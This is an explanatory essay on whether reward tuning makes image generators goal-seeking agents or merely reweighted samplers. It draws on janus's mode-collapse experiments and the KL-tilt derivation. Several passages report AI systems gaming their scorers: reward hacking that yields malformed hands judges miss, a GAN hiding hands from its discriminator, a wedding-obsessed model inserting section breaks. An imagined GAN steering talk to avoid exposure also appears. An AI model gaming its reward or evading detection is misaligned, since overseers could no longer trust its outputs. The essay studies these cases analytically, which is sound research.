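# Simulators, agents and reward-tuned image generators

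## How image generators are trained, and where the two descriptions come from

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large set of captioned images what pictures look like and how words go with them. In post-training, developers adjust it towards pictures that people prefer. The last part of post-training is now often reward tuning, which trains the generator further so that its outputs score higher with a reward model or some other scorer. Reward tuning uses reinforcement learning or a related method. In reinforcement learning, the system produces something, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A base model is the generator after pretraining and before any reward tuning.

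Many language models are trained in the same two phases. In a well-known account by writers on AI, pretraining produces a "simulator", and reinforcement learning turns it into an "agent". Both terms got their current meanings in discussions of text models. Whether they suit image generators depends partly on how those generators are trained.

### Pretraining: undoing noise

Most leading image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both make a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, a process called denoising. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out three mathematical routes to this idea and shows that they all describe the same process, which gradually transforms noise into the distribution of the training data. The flow version is the easiest to follow.

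One round of flow training, in the notation of *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), runs like this. The training program takes a real image x from the data and draws a sheet of random noise ε of the same size. It picks a number t at random between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·x

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the untouched image. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and has to output x − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the image. The program measures the squared error of that output and nudges the network's weights to reduce it. Then it draws another image, fresh noise and a new t. Suppose a single pixel has the value 0.8 in the photograph and −0.4 in the noise, and t comes out at 0.25. The network's input at that pixel is −0.1, and the right answer is 1.2. (In practice the blending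 usually happens on a compressed encoding of the image, which a separate network afterwards expands into pixels.)

Many different pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend, so the network cannot tell which pair was used. Its expected error is smallest when it outputs the average of all the directions compatible with the blend. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) states this result as the starting point for sampling. To generate a picture, a sampler starts from fresh noise, gets a direction from the network, moves a short distance along it and repeats. Krea recommends 52 steps for the base version of its Krea 2 model. Early in the run, nearly any picture that suits the prompt is compatible with the noise, so the average direction points towards a blur. As shapes become clearer, fewer pictures remain compatible and detail appears. A rollout is one complete run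 of generation, from the prompt and initial noise to the finished output. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the initial noise alone determines which of the possible pictures comes out.

Pretraining involves no rollout. It never feeds the network's output for one blend back in as the next input, and it never finishes or scores a picture. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* states that training needs no numerical integration, meaning no stepping from noise to image. Pretraining compares the network's predicted directions with the data, so it cannot favour a step because of the picture it would lead to forty steps later. A network that predicted these directions perfectly would produce each kind of image as often as the data contain it. If one in thirty images with the caption "fox" is a woodcut, about one in thirty of the network's foxes would be a woodcut.

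Developers shape those frequencies before training starts, so the distribution that a base model matches already reflects their choices. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe removing duplicates and over-represented concepts from their pretraining data. They also built classifiers to filter out AI-generated images, because they found that even a small proportion of them biased the model's output.

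Autoregressive image models work much more like language models. In the usual design, an encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches and replaces each patch with an entry from a fixed codebook. This turns the picture into a string of tokens, the small units that language models also use for text. The network receives the caption and the tokens so far, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the actual next token. To generate an image, a program samples one token at a time and appends it to the string until the grid is full, and then a decoder turns the string into pixels. Here too, all the image tokens the network receives in pretraining come from real pictures, so pretraining involves no finished image of the model's own. Because images and text share the same format, one network can handle both. When a multimodal language model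 produces an image itself, rather than sending a prompt to a separate image model, this is called native image generation.

### Reward models and what developers want from them

A low denoising error does not guarantee a picture that people like. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that they use reward tuning because the pretraining objective does not directly capture how people judge composition, texture or faithfulness to the prompt. The difficulty is partly technical, because ordinary training needs a target for every output value, and a judgment about the whole image, such as "good composition", does not provide one. The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists aesthetic quality and compliance with safety guidelines among the aims that standard losses handle badly for this reason. Reinforcement learning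 can instead use a single score for each picture.

A reward model supplies that number. It is a learned function that gives an output a score standing in for human judgement, such as appeal or match to the prompt. The usual training data are pairs: two images made from one prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. A standard formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. In the version that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses, the probability that a person prefers image A to image B for the same prompt is

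P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Once trained, it can score a single image with nothing to compare it to.

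*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from around 5 million pairs of votes on images from more than 100 generators, collected between April 2025 and June 2026. Its score reflects overall appeal and does not explicitly measure whether the image contains what the prompt specified, so the developers added separate scores for missing content and unwanted additions.

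Reward models can also be trained on data other than votes. Xu and colleagues compared a reward model trained on pairs with one trained on absolute ratings from 1 to 5. They preferred the images produced by tuning against the ratings-based model, and support this choice with a set of side-by-side examples. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which presents a family of image and video models, used no votes for its reward model. It assumed that an image from the pretrained checkpoint is worse than one from a later, fine-tuned checkpoint, and that both are worse than a real image, and trained the reward model on that ranking. This is a sensible shortcut, but the score reflects human judgement only as far as the assumption holds. With any of these sources, the generator learns directly from the reward model's scores and at most indirectly from people.

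Most image reward models are built from a network that already relates images to text. *DiT-Reward* (2026) instead builds one from a pretrained image generator, on the reasoning that a network able to synthesise good images must already represent quality and fit to the prompt. Either kind of reward model can rank finished images for a user, without changing the generator, or be used for reward tuning.

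In reward tuning, the generator makes a group of finished pictures for one prompt. The reward model scores each picture, and the training procedure changes the weights so that rollouts like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Later sections cover the algorithms that determine how the score reaches the separate denoising steps. The gains can be solid but not dramatic. Xu and colleagues report that the tuned version of Qwen-Image-2.0 rated 78 Elo points above its base model in an arena, where models are compared head to head. On the usual Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 61 comparisons in 100.

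Reward tuning rarely comes straight after pretraining. Lee and colleagues put several stages in between for Krea 2. These include supervised fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic images, and preference optimisation, which learns from chosen and rejected images. They then run reinforcement learning with four reward models, one each for general aesthetics, following the prompt, rendering text and structural errors. A finished product's polished look could therefore have begun before the reward models were used.

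Lee and colleagues found that tuning for aesthetics and prompt-following alone could yield images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted lettering, which general-purpose judges often missed. The reward model for structural errors was added to correct this. The problem is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A generator can do this without planning to. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used reward models also miss structural artifacts.

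Developers can limit such cases with a KL penalty, a training term that penalises the tuned model for moving its output distribution away from the base model's. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the tuned model produces some outputs much more often than the base model did. Xu and colleagues write out a convenient substitute for flow models, which feeds the same noisy image to the tuned network and the frozen original and penalises the squared difference between the two directions they return. With an exact KL penalty, the best compromise between reward and closeness to the base model is the tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying the base model's probability for each output by an exponential of that output's reward and then renormalising. The view that reward tuning only reweights existing images starts from that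 formula.

### Mode collapse and the house style

Mode collapse is a large loss of variety in which a model gives nearly the same output again and again. An observer can check for it by entering one prompt twenty times with fresh noise each time. Given "a fox walking in the snow", a varied model might produce a distant shape at dusk, a watercolour, a blurred snapshot and so on, while a collapsed model produces twenty close variants of a single fox, centred and lit from the same side. Any one of those twenty may be an excellent picture. According to the web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, the problem persists partly because anyone can see the default output improve, while the lost variety shows only across a large body of outputs.

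Most people have seen a milder form of this, the house style that users of image products learn to recognise. The same page mentions "the Midjourney look", named after the image service. Krea (2026), announcing Krea 2, complained that image models handle complicated prompts well but tend to return something "polished, safe, and nice". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of an earlier model the two companies made together, describes an oversaturated "AI look". Lee and colleagues claim more broadly that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. These statements all come from companies promoting a product as the cure, and none is a measurement, but they agree with one another and with what users report. A house style is weaker than full mode collapse. Pictures of a fox and a harbour can share their lighting and finish and still differ, and a generator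 can have a strong look across prompts while producing fairly varied images for each one.

Developers sometimes narrow a model's range of outputs on purpose. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, a second-hand account of how Krea trained that earlier model, describes mode collapse in post-training as intentional. By this account, the developers compress the range of outputs into a more "opinionated" one that they find beautiful, so the loss of variety reflects their taste. They needed a base model that earlier tuning had not already narrowed, and Black Forest Labs supplied one with 12 billion parameters.

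Krea 2 shows that the sameness can also arise outside the image generator. In Krea's system, a language model called a prompt expander first rewrites the user's short request as a detailed caption. Lee and colleagues tuned the expander by reinforcement learning on the quality of the resulting images. They warn that such expanders can learn one safe, high-reward house style. To counter this, they added a reward for visual difference among the images in a group. When they tried to phase it out, the model quickly collapsed towards less varied output once the reward's weight became too small, so they kept it on throughout. A user who sees only the images could easily attribute the sameness to the image generator when it comes from the expander.

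Krea also released two versions of the model to the public. It describes Krea 2 RAW as a diverse and malleable pretrained checkpoint without post-training, and Krea 2 Turbo as a fast version for everyday use. Turbo went through both post-training and distillation, a further round of training that lets it make an image in 8 steps. Comparing these two versions alone therefore can't show whether a difference in variety comes from post-training or distillation.

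A repeated output is also not necessarily an attractor, which is an output or motif that generation returns to even after being pushed off course. Twenty similar foxes establish repetition, but to find an attractor, someone has to disturb a rollout partway, for instance by painting over the half-formed fox, and see whether the same fox comes back.

### Simulators, simulacra and agents

A writer using the name janus proposed the simulator vocabulary in September 2022, in a long post about GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. A simulator is a model trained to match the distribution of its data. It can produce many kinds of content and favours none beyond its frequency in the data. A language model of this kind will continue a sermon or a fraudulent email, depending on which opening it is given. A base image model appears to fit the definition about as well, since it will produce a child's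 crayon drawing or a badly lit snapshot as readily as a studio portrait if the prompt calls for it. janus meant the term to cover models of any kind of data, including images, although nearly all of the post's examples are text.

A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is something a simulator generates, such as a character in a story, as distinct from the simulator itself. A villain in a generated story may scheme for power, but this is not evidence that the network is ambitious, because it would continue the story just as well with his arrest. It is less obvious what the simulacrum would be in a picture, since a painted villain has a face and a posture but takes no actions.

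An agent is a system whose behaviour is best explained by its choosing actions for their effect on an outcome, and which finds other means when one is blocked. If a road is closed, a taxi driver takes another street to the same address. This definition is based on behaviour and does not require feelings or awareness. The second condition is important because many things produce a result reliably without being agents. A loaded die rolls more sixes than a fair one, but it would not find another way to roll a six if someone filed down the weighted side. Among image generators, the equivalent is a sharpened sampler, which produces high-scoring outputs more often than its base model did, without pursuing anything. On an ordinary prompt, a sharpened sampler and an agent could return the same picture.

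The argument about language models is that pretraining produces a simulator, which has no preferences, and that reinforcement learning turns it into an agent, which does. One view is that the same argument applies to image generators tuned against a reward model, and that they lose variety because they have acquired preferences. A more deflationary view is that reward tuning only reweights the images the model already produced, so the result is a sharpened sampler and the loss of variety is an effect of the reweighting. Others would say that neither "simulator" nor "agent" describes a device that makes pictures.

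## The view that reward training turns a simulator into an agent

In the September 2022 post, janus argued at length that training on prediction gives a model no goals of its own, but wrote much less about the claim that reinforcement learning does. Most of the evidence people cite for the latter claim comes from experiments on a single OpenAI model, which janus published two months later.

### Why prediction should not produce an agent

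janus starts from the way training scores a language model. At each step, the training program charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This charge, called log loss, is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose that after a certain phrase the data continue with "snow" 70% of the time and "rain" 30% of the time. A model that reports 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that reports 99% and 1% has an average loss of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model to keep "rain" as a live possibility.

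A reward for being right has a different effect. Suppose the model must pick one word and earns a point if the word matches the data. Picking "snow" every time earns 0.7 points on average, while picking "snow" 70% of the time and "rain" 30% of the time earns only 0.58, so the best strategy never outputs "rain". janus argues more generally that log loss favours a spread of answers when the evidence is incomplete, while a system that maximises some quantity has no reason to become more random when it is unsure.

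The next premise is that pretraining involves no rollout for either text or images. Training scores each prediction immediately against text that somebody has already written. janus concludes that there is no reason to expect the model to form preferences about the consequences of its output, and compares this with a rival idea, that GPT is an agent that cares about predicting text well. Such an agent ought to write very predictable text, to make its next prediction easier, and to resist being switched off. Training encourages neither, because the model's output never affects which text it has to predict next.

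janus adds a premise about the data. Human writing records people with incompatible aims, and much of it, such as the year in a timestamp, serves nobody's aim in particular. No single goal would explain it all, so a good predictor has no reason to share the goals of the characters it generates. In a system like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the trained network and the agent that plays are the same thing. In GPT they come apart, and janus puts the agency in the simulacra.

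The argument has weaknesses, and janus acknowledges some of them. It assumes that a network trained to predict learns to do that, rather than something else that also scores well. janus also concedes in a footnote that scoring is not strictly one step at a time, because training adjusts the work done at one token so that it helps with later tokens. One critic in the comments rejected the word "simulator" altogether, pointing out that some text cannot be predicted by retracing how the writer produced it. If a page shows a scrambled code and then the password behind it, the writer knew the password first, but a predictor has to work backwards from the code. The same critic still thought that the short-sightedness of the training signal explained much of how GPT behaves, and the premise about scoring can hold even if "simulator" is the wrong word.

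Reinforcement learning instead scores the result of a whole rollout, or trajectory, so a choice that looks poor in isolation can still become more likely if it leads to a better result. This is the first stage of training that favours choices for what they lead to, which is the best reason to expect it to produce an agent.

janus does write that reinforcement learning "produces agents by default". The sentence comes from a short list of definitions that janus gave GPT, to see whether it could complete the entry for "simulators". Elsewhere the post leaves open how a pretrained simulator would change under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model learned from people's judgments. So in September 2022 the second half of the argument was an expectation, based on systems that had not begun as general predictors.

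### What text-davinci-002 did

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 8 November 2022, seemed to confirm the expectation. janus wrote it while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It compares two models that OpenAI then offered to developers, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. janus believed at the time that OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

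When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there is no one answer and that it is up to the individual to decide. At most points in the reply, it gave one token a very high probability, often above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely. janus first suspected that the tuning examples included a stock answer for controversial questions, which the question about bugs happened to trigger. janus also had the model continue a mock forum story told by a lawyer whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had hired to defend its rights. In run after run, the narrator walked out almost as soon as the story had started. The stock-answer explanation fits this case badly, because OpenAI's tuning data are unlikely to have contained anything similar.

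In the best-known result, janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model, text-davinci-002, strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the tuned model's favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates them might show some bias. To rule this out, janus asked for the roll of a fair die, and the answers were still lopsided. The bias mostly disappeared when the prompt looked like a Python programming session. The tuned model's ranking of the numbers also seemed unrelated to the base model's, which counts against the idea that tuning only exaggerated existing tendencies.

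A simpler explanation would be that tuning had lowered the temperature. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random when a program samples from it. If pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, sampling at temperature T uses

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and lower values sharpen it. If tuning had only sharpened the distribution, raising the temperature would restore the variety. When janus tried this, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 produced incoherent text, although the reply stayed close to its usual course until a nonsense token disrupted it.

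An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the stock answer's next token has a probability of 99%, the one sensible alternative has 0.95%, and 50,000 nonsense tokens split the remaining 0.05% equally. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results. The sensible alternative rises only to about 1.6%, while the nonsense tokens together reach about 82%. The web page *mode collapse* describes the same problem in tuned models generally, where raising the temperature no longer yields varied answers. This failure rules out a uniform sharpening of the base model, but it isn't evidence of an agent, because any tuning that raised some answers and lowered others by uneven amounts would leave a distribution that no single temperature could repair.

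janus then looked for attractors by editing a reply partway through and letting the model carry on. In one test, janus inserted a remark that people who believe in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The continuation accommodated the remark, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide. Most small edits had a similar result, though one got the model to say that bugs are probably real. janus had found nothing comparable in the base model, even at low temperatures. These edits come closer than repetition does to testing for an agent, because they put something in the way. They are still a handful of trials on one question, run at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most likely token. A strong habit of closing with one stock sentence would survive the same edits.

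*Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts an anecdote that janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had accidentally tuned a GPT model too far against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story it was given to continue, the model ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot got there by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

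That section break is the closest example in the discussion to the second half of the definition of an agent, finding other means when one is blocked. janus read it as possibly an early form of power-seeking, since a break frees the model from everything the earlier text had fixed. janus also made two testable predictions, that the model would insert a break more often when the opening offered no short route to a wedding, and that further tuning would increase the habit. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate. Nobody has published the outputs, the number of breaks or a comparison with the base model, which would also sometimes insert section breaks in fiction.

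janus was careful about what all this meant. The post remarks that the behaviour of text-davinci-002, where it collapses, resembles "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", and immediately adds that janus does not yet know the significance of the observation. People who cite the experiments as proof that reward training makes agents claim more than janus did.

### The correction and the entropy measurements

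Eleven days later janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF but with another method that used the same human feedback data. OpenAI's documentation later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. Like pretraining, supervised fine-tuning scores predictions of fixed text one token at a time.

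This is a serious problem for the argument. The training that produced the stock answers and the favourite number scored single steps, and on janus's own premises such training should not produce an agent. The one remaining defence of the agent view is that human raters judged whole outputs before any of them entered the training set, so judgments of complete results did shape the model indirectly. But then the sameness may come simply from training on a narrow set of approved answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues find in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that supervised fine-tuning often has this effect, because it biases a model towards fine-tuning data that vary much less than the pretraining data. They also find that the loss of variety in meaning gets worse as models get larger.

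janus kept the claim that RLHF also causes mode collapse, on the strength of two other cases. One was the wedding story. The other was an OpenAI summariser, tuned too hard against a reward model, that forced posts into one odd template complete with misspellings such as "postponees". In both cases the developers had pushed the tuning beyond what they would put in a product.

In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture tested an ordinary RLHF model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options:

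H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An even spread of probability over the 101 integers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If one number has 70% of the probability and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the entropy falls to about 2.9 bits.

The collapse onto 97 did not recur in text-davinci-003. Over four prompts, the researchers found no consistent pattern of higher entropy in the base model. They also reran the lawyer's story on the original davinci, at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output. The narrator also left in six of those ten continuations, so the ending that had seemed strange in the tuned model was partly just a likely one for that story. They suggest that the KL penalty protects RLHF models from such collapse, since a model that has to stay close to its base model's distribution must also keep a fairly similar entropy. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no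 such penalty.

These measurements indicate that RLHF did not cause the best-known case of lost variety, but they don't rule out that it reduces variety in general. Two of the four prompts imitated computer sessions, one of them in Python, and janus had already found that a Python prompt restored most of the variety. The researchers say they are confident but not certain. They also note that, according to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the RLHF version's probabilities matched its accuracy less well than the base model's did.

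A commenter pointed out that entropy at the next token can miss sameness in the finished text. The model that always reached a wedding might have had many options at every word and still ended every story the same way. Comparing whole outputs by meaning would be a better test. One of the researchers had tried this with an OpenAI tool that is meant to place texts with similar meanings close together, but it put similar answers far apart, and the attempt went no further. Images have the same problem, since two pictures can differ in almost every pixel and still show the same fox in the same pose.

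### Whether a good answer should vary

The most direct challenge to janus's reading came in a comment under the original post. The comment appears to be by Paul Christiano, since another commenter credits its main guess to "Paul". He wrote that OpenAI wanted text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could, not to sample from possible worlds. If a user asks whether something is true and the model puts the chance at 80%, it should answer "Probably" every time. Answering "Yes" in 80% of runs and "No" in the rest would sample faithfully but would not answer the question well. Much of the lost variety was therefore intended. He guessed that tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to its most likely answer, and that this habit would carry over to unfamiliar prompts, like the lawyer's story, without any deeper change.

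That guess does not explain 97, which was not the base model's most likely answer. He had another explanation, which also applies directly to pictures. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, and the score does not depend on how often the model being trained gives that answer, so repeating 97 is not penalised. People care about the whole spread of answers, but the training signal does not include that preference. An image reward model that scores one picture of a fox at a time has the same limitation, unless developers add a separate reward for difference, as Krea did. Christiano's explanation for the wedding parties was that a weak judge of sentiment was more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which made a wedding the best-scoring continuation of any story.

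Another commenter proposed a mechanism that is probably the best case for the agent reading. A base model always has to infer what sort of person is writing, because its data come from millions of people. Tuning against one fixed reward model rewards the same imagined writer every time, which removes the uncertainty about who is writing and therefore the variety in the output. This would also explain the Python result. A random-number function works the same way whichever character is writing, so tuning would not have needed to change that part of the model.

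A third commenter accepted most of the facts but still called the tuned model a simulator. In this commenter's view, the model behaves as though its pretraining data had come from a slightly different world, one with far more hedging and politeness. If someone interrupts a wedding toast with an insult, the text becomes wholesome again because that is what usually happens in such a world, and the section break is the quickest way to return to a likely scene.

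The two commenters expect the model to produce much the same text on ordinary prompts, so more examples of similar outputs cannot show which of them is right. A test would have to block the model's usual route to a high score and check whether it takes a new one that would be unlikely even in a world where the usual route is blocked. The wedding model may have done this once, but the outputs have not been published.

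### The generator that hides hands

janus's September post contains an image case of its own, in an appendix on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is an older kind of image generator that trains two networks against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator never receives a real picture. It learns only from how well its own finished pictures fool the discriminator. The term "mode collapse" comes from GANs, which are notorious for it.

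The example is a GAN that always draws anime characters in poses that hide their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and a bad one helps the discriminator tell that a picture is generated. The generator can avoid this problem because it controls which pictures it produces, and the discriminator judges it only on those. A model trained on prediction can't avoid hands, because its training data contain them and it takes a loss on every one it predicts badly.

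Reward tuning closely resembles this, with the reward model in the discriminator's place. A reward model that penalises malformed hands, like the one Krea added for structural errors, could in principle train a generator either to draw hands better or to hide them, for example in pockets. This makes the case for applying the argument to images stronger than it would be with the text experiments alone.

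Still, a character with her hands behind her back does not show that the generator is an agent. Such poses exist in the data, and training that favours passing pictures would make them more common even if nothing in the network aims to pass. An agent should also respond to an obstacle. If a prompt demanded two open palms raised to the viewer, a generator that pursued a high score might add gloves or crop the picture at the wrist, while a sharpened sampler would more likely draw bad hands. janus describes no such test, and the post uses the word "agent" only for an imagined text GAN that steers conversations away from subjects that might expose it as a machine.

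The list below is an inference from how developers train image generators. It does not come from janus, whose post includes diffusion models only in a table of "quasi-simulators".

- *Pretraining scores single steps with a proper scoring rule.* This holds exactly for autoregressive image models, which use log loss on each token. It holds with a qualification for diffusion and flow models. Their squared error rewards the correct average direction, not a full set of probabilities, but the correct averages at every noise level together determine the whole distribution.
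- *Pretraining never samples and judges the model's own output.* This holds for both types. It fails for GANs.
- *The data record many agents with conflicting goals.* This holds only weakly. Pictures show people who have goals, but a still image rarely records a series of choices.
- *Reward tuning judges whole trajectories.* This holds when a reward model scores the finished picture. The trajectory is short, though, and contains no other party whose reactions the generator could learn to influence.
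- *Judging whole trajectories produces an agent by default.* Nobody has established this for image generators, and the experiments on text-davinci-002 did not establish it for language models.
- *A loss of variety is a sign that an agent has appeared.* This fails for text, since supervised fine-tuning alone can cause the loss, and there is no obvious reason why it should be a better sign in pictures.

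## The view that reward training only reweights what the model already produced

A generator can lose most of its variety without acquiring any preferences, even when no temperature setting would restore that variety. The argument for this rests on a short derivation of the exact distribution that tuning with a KL penalty targets, which is the base model's own distribution with some outputs made more common and others rarer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presents the result for language models and concludes that reinforcement learning is not a good framework for thinking about this kind of tuning. The derivation doesn't depend on the outputs being text, so it also applies to images.

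### Deriving the tilted distribution

For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the base model's probability of producing a finished picture x, q(x) the tuned model's probability of producing it, and r(x) the picture's score. Without a penalty, the tuning objective is the average score, Σ q(x)·r(x). The best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring picture, or shares it among the pictures that tie for first place. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would remain the optimum even if the reward model captured human taste perfectly and the training run tried every possible output.

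A KL penalty of strength β changes the quantity that training maximises to

J(q) = Σ q(x)·r(x) − β·Σ q(x)·log[q(x) / p(x)]

The second sum is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model. Because r(x) equals β·log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −β·Σ q(x)·log[q(x) / (p(x)·exp(r(x)/β))]

The expression p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it:

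p\*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Replacing p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) with Z·p\*(x) in the formula for J gives

J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q, p\*)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when q equals the tilted distribution p\*.

The formula for p\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then renormalises. Here the base model is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood. Subtracting a constant from every score so that the highest becomes zero leaves p\* unchanged and puts exp(r(x)/β) between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as the probability that an editor accepts the picture. The tilted distribution then gives the probability of each picture, given that the editor accepted it.

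A program could sample from this distribution without any tuning. It would generate pictures with the base model, accept each one with the editor's probability and delete the rest. Korbak and colleagues describe this filtering as another way to sample from a target of this kind. The generator is still the base model, and all the preferences belong to the editor.

Pretraining could produce the same distribution. Suppose a developer copied each picture in the training data in proportion to exp(r(x)/β) and trained a new model from scratch. A perfect predictor of the enlarged data set would produce the tilted distribution, although its training never involved a rollout or a reward. By janus's premises, this model is a simulator. Anyone who takes the tilted distribution alone as proof of an agent would have to call this model an agent too.

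### A worked example

Suppose the base model responds to the prompt "a baker" with snapshots 60% of the time, illustrations 30% and glossy portraits 10%. The reward model scores every snapshot 0, every illustration 0.5 and every glossy portrait 1.

| | Snapshots | Illustrations | Glossy portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
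| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Base probabilities squared | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

For β = 0.2, the exponentials of 0, 2.5 and 5 are 1, about 12.2 and about 148.4. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 0.60, 3.65 and 14.84. Their total, Z, is about 19.10, and dividing each product by Z gives the shares in the table.

As the penalty weakens, the most common kind of picture changes from snapshots to illustrations when β falls to about 0.72, and then to glossy portraits at about 0.46. One in ten of the base model's pictures was already a glossy portrait, and the formula has only changed how often they appear. A user who saw only the model at β = 0.1 might wrongly conclude that tuning had added the glossy style.

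The last row of the table shows what a temperature of 0.5 would do to the base model. Squaring the probabilities makes the favourite more dominant, but no temperature can change which kind is the favourite. Nor can a higher temperature reverse the tilt. Applied to the model at β = 0.1, a temperature of 2 gives shares of about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.86. Higher settings bring the three kinds closer to a third each, and snapshots never regain the lead. A tilt is therefore compatible with janus's temperature test and with the tuned model's preference for 97. (A diffusion sampler has no exact counterpart of the temperature setting, so for pictures the comparison works best with an autoregressive generator.)

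The correction about how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 weakens this view less than it weakens the agent view. Fine-tuning a model on outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7 is a crude version of the editor's filter, because it teaches the model to imitate the model outputs that raters accepted. The demonstrations written by people do not fit the formula, because no base model produced them.

The formula could also account for the wedding parties. Suppose that, for one story, the base model reaches a wedding by plausible steps in 10% of runs and by a section break in 0.1%. For a bleaker story, the figures are 0.001% and 0.1%. If all the weddings earn the same score, tilting multiplies all these probabilities by the same factor before renormalising, so about 1% of weddings in the first story and 99% in the second still follow a section break. With a factor of 10,000, about 91% of the bleaker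 story's runs end in a wedding.

The tilted distribution therefore implies both of janus's predictions: section breaks are more common after bleaker openings, and more common still with further tuning, which amounts to a larger factor. Confirming these predictions would not show that the model was an agent, because a sharpened sampler also turns to the next available route when the usual one becomes unlikely, provided the base model sometimes took that route. Evidence for an agent would have to be detours that occur more often than the tilt predicts.

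### Conditioning a simulator

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) turn this derivation about distributions into a hypothesis about what a tuned network is. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the data that might have reached its training set, and they explicitly include models that produce images. A prompt conditions the predictor by narrowing its predictions to cases where the prompt is part of the data. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that tuning with human feedback does the same thing less directly, by adding a condition that the reward specifies. If so, the tuned model is still a predictor rather than an agent. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

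On this account, the penalty strength β determines how far the evidence moves the predictor. A strong penalty gives a modest update, while having no penalty amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth. For example, suppose the reward is 1 if a cat appears in a camera frame and 0 otherwise. Maximising that reward amounts to conditioning on the presence of a cat. According to the formula, frames without cats disappear, while blurred cats and sleeping cats keep their relative frequencies because they all score 1.

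Their other example is closer to what image developers do. If the reward is how beautiful people find the picture, it is unclear what condition the model would learn. It might predict pictures from a more beautiful world, pictures that suit the particular raters, or pictures by someone who wants the raters' approval. These could all score equally well in training but differ on unfamiliar prompts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of a probability as the reward, such as the probability that a person would say the output has some property. With β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the target of tuning is an ordinary conditional distribution.

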